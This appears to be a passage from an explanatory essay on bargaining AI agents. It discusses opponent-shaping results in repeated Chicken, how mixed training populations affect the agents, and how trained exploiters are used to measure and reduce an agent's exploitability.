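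*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) shows how strongly this kind of training can change an agent. In its experiment, a small language model played repeated Chicken, where each player goes straight or swerves. Going straight earns a high reward if the other player swerves, but both do badly if neither swerves. The partner updated its policy after every 20 rounds to increase its own reward. The agent updated only after five such blocks, using its total reward, so it could gain by influencing what the partner learned.

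Two ordinary learners averaged 2.00 points each, because some runs favoured one player and some the other. The agent trained to influence its partner averaged 2.98 and left the partner with 1.01. It stopped swerving early in training, and the partner learned to give way. The joint payoff barely changed, so the agent's whole gain came from its partner. An accommodating bargainer that keeps learning after release could lose out in the same way.

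Training only with learners that give way can leave an agent poorly prepared for partners that don't. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several training methods in another version of Chicken. Agents trained by two earlier methods kept going straight and mostly crashed when they met an agent that wouldn't yield. They also had the two lowest scores against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suspect that these agents had trained only with simple learners and had mainly learned to exploit them.

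Their own method initially used copies of the agent in 40% of training, simple learners in another 40%, and fixed strategies in the rest. The resulting agent had the highest self-play score in Chicken, even though it had trained on the prisoner's dilemma. A mixture like this seems better suited to bargaining than learners alone, because the agent needs to practise both holding firm and reaching agreement. This approach still relies on real partners adjusting about as readily as the training partners did. An agent that expects a quick concession could lose many deals with a company that updates its negotiator once a year.

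### Testing with a new exploiter

After training, developers can freeze the agent and train a new opponent to earn as much from it as possible. Lee and colleagues did this repeatedly, each time adding the new opponent to the training population and training the agent further. In Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this reduced the agent's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

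In bargaining, developers need a different measure, because giving in to a partner who will never move is already a best response. They can check whether the exploiter earns more than it would from an even split. The exploiter can get 9 if the agent accommodates any demand up to 9, but only 6 if the agent refuses to take less than 4. If the agent accepts unfair demands with the probabilities above, the exploiter always averages less than 5.

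This test assumes an unusually capable partner that can bargain with the agent many times and keep whatever tactics work. Most real partners will have less opportunity to learn, so the result may overstate the immediate danger. But the search may also miss a weakness that someone else later finds.

Wang and colleagues also used their test to improve the agents. They had each model summarise its most damaging negotiations as a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. Against the same opponent, the models' average results rose from losses of between 2 and 25 points to gains of between 2 and 9. The rules mostly stopped the models from accepting losses, but the gains were still far short of the 20 points an even split would have given them.

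The original opponent couldn't respond to the new rules. When the researchers ran the search again against the repaired agents, most still did well, but a minority needed further rounds of repair. Developers should therefore train a new exploiter after every change to the agent, including when they add any of these safeguards.
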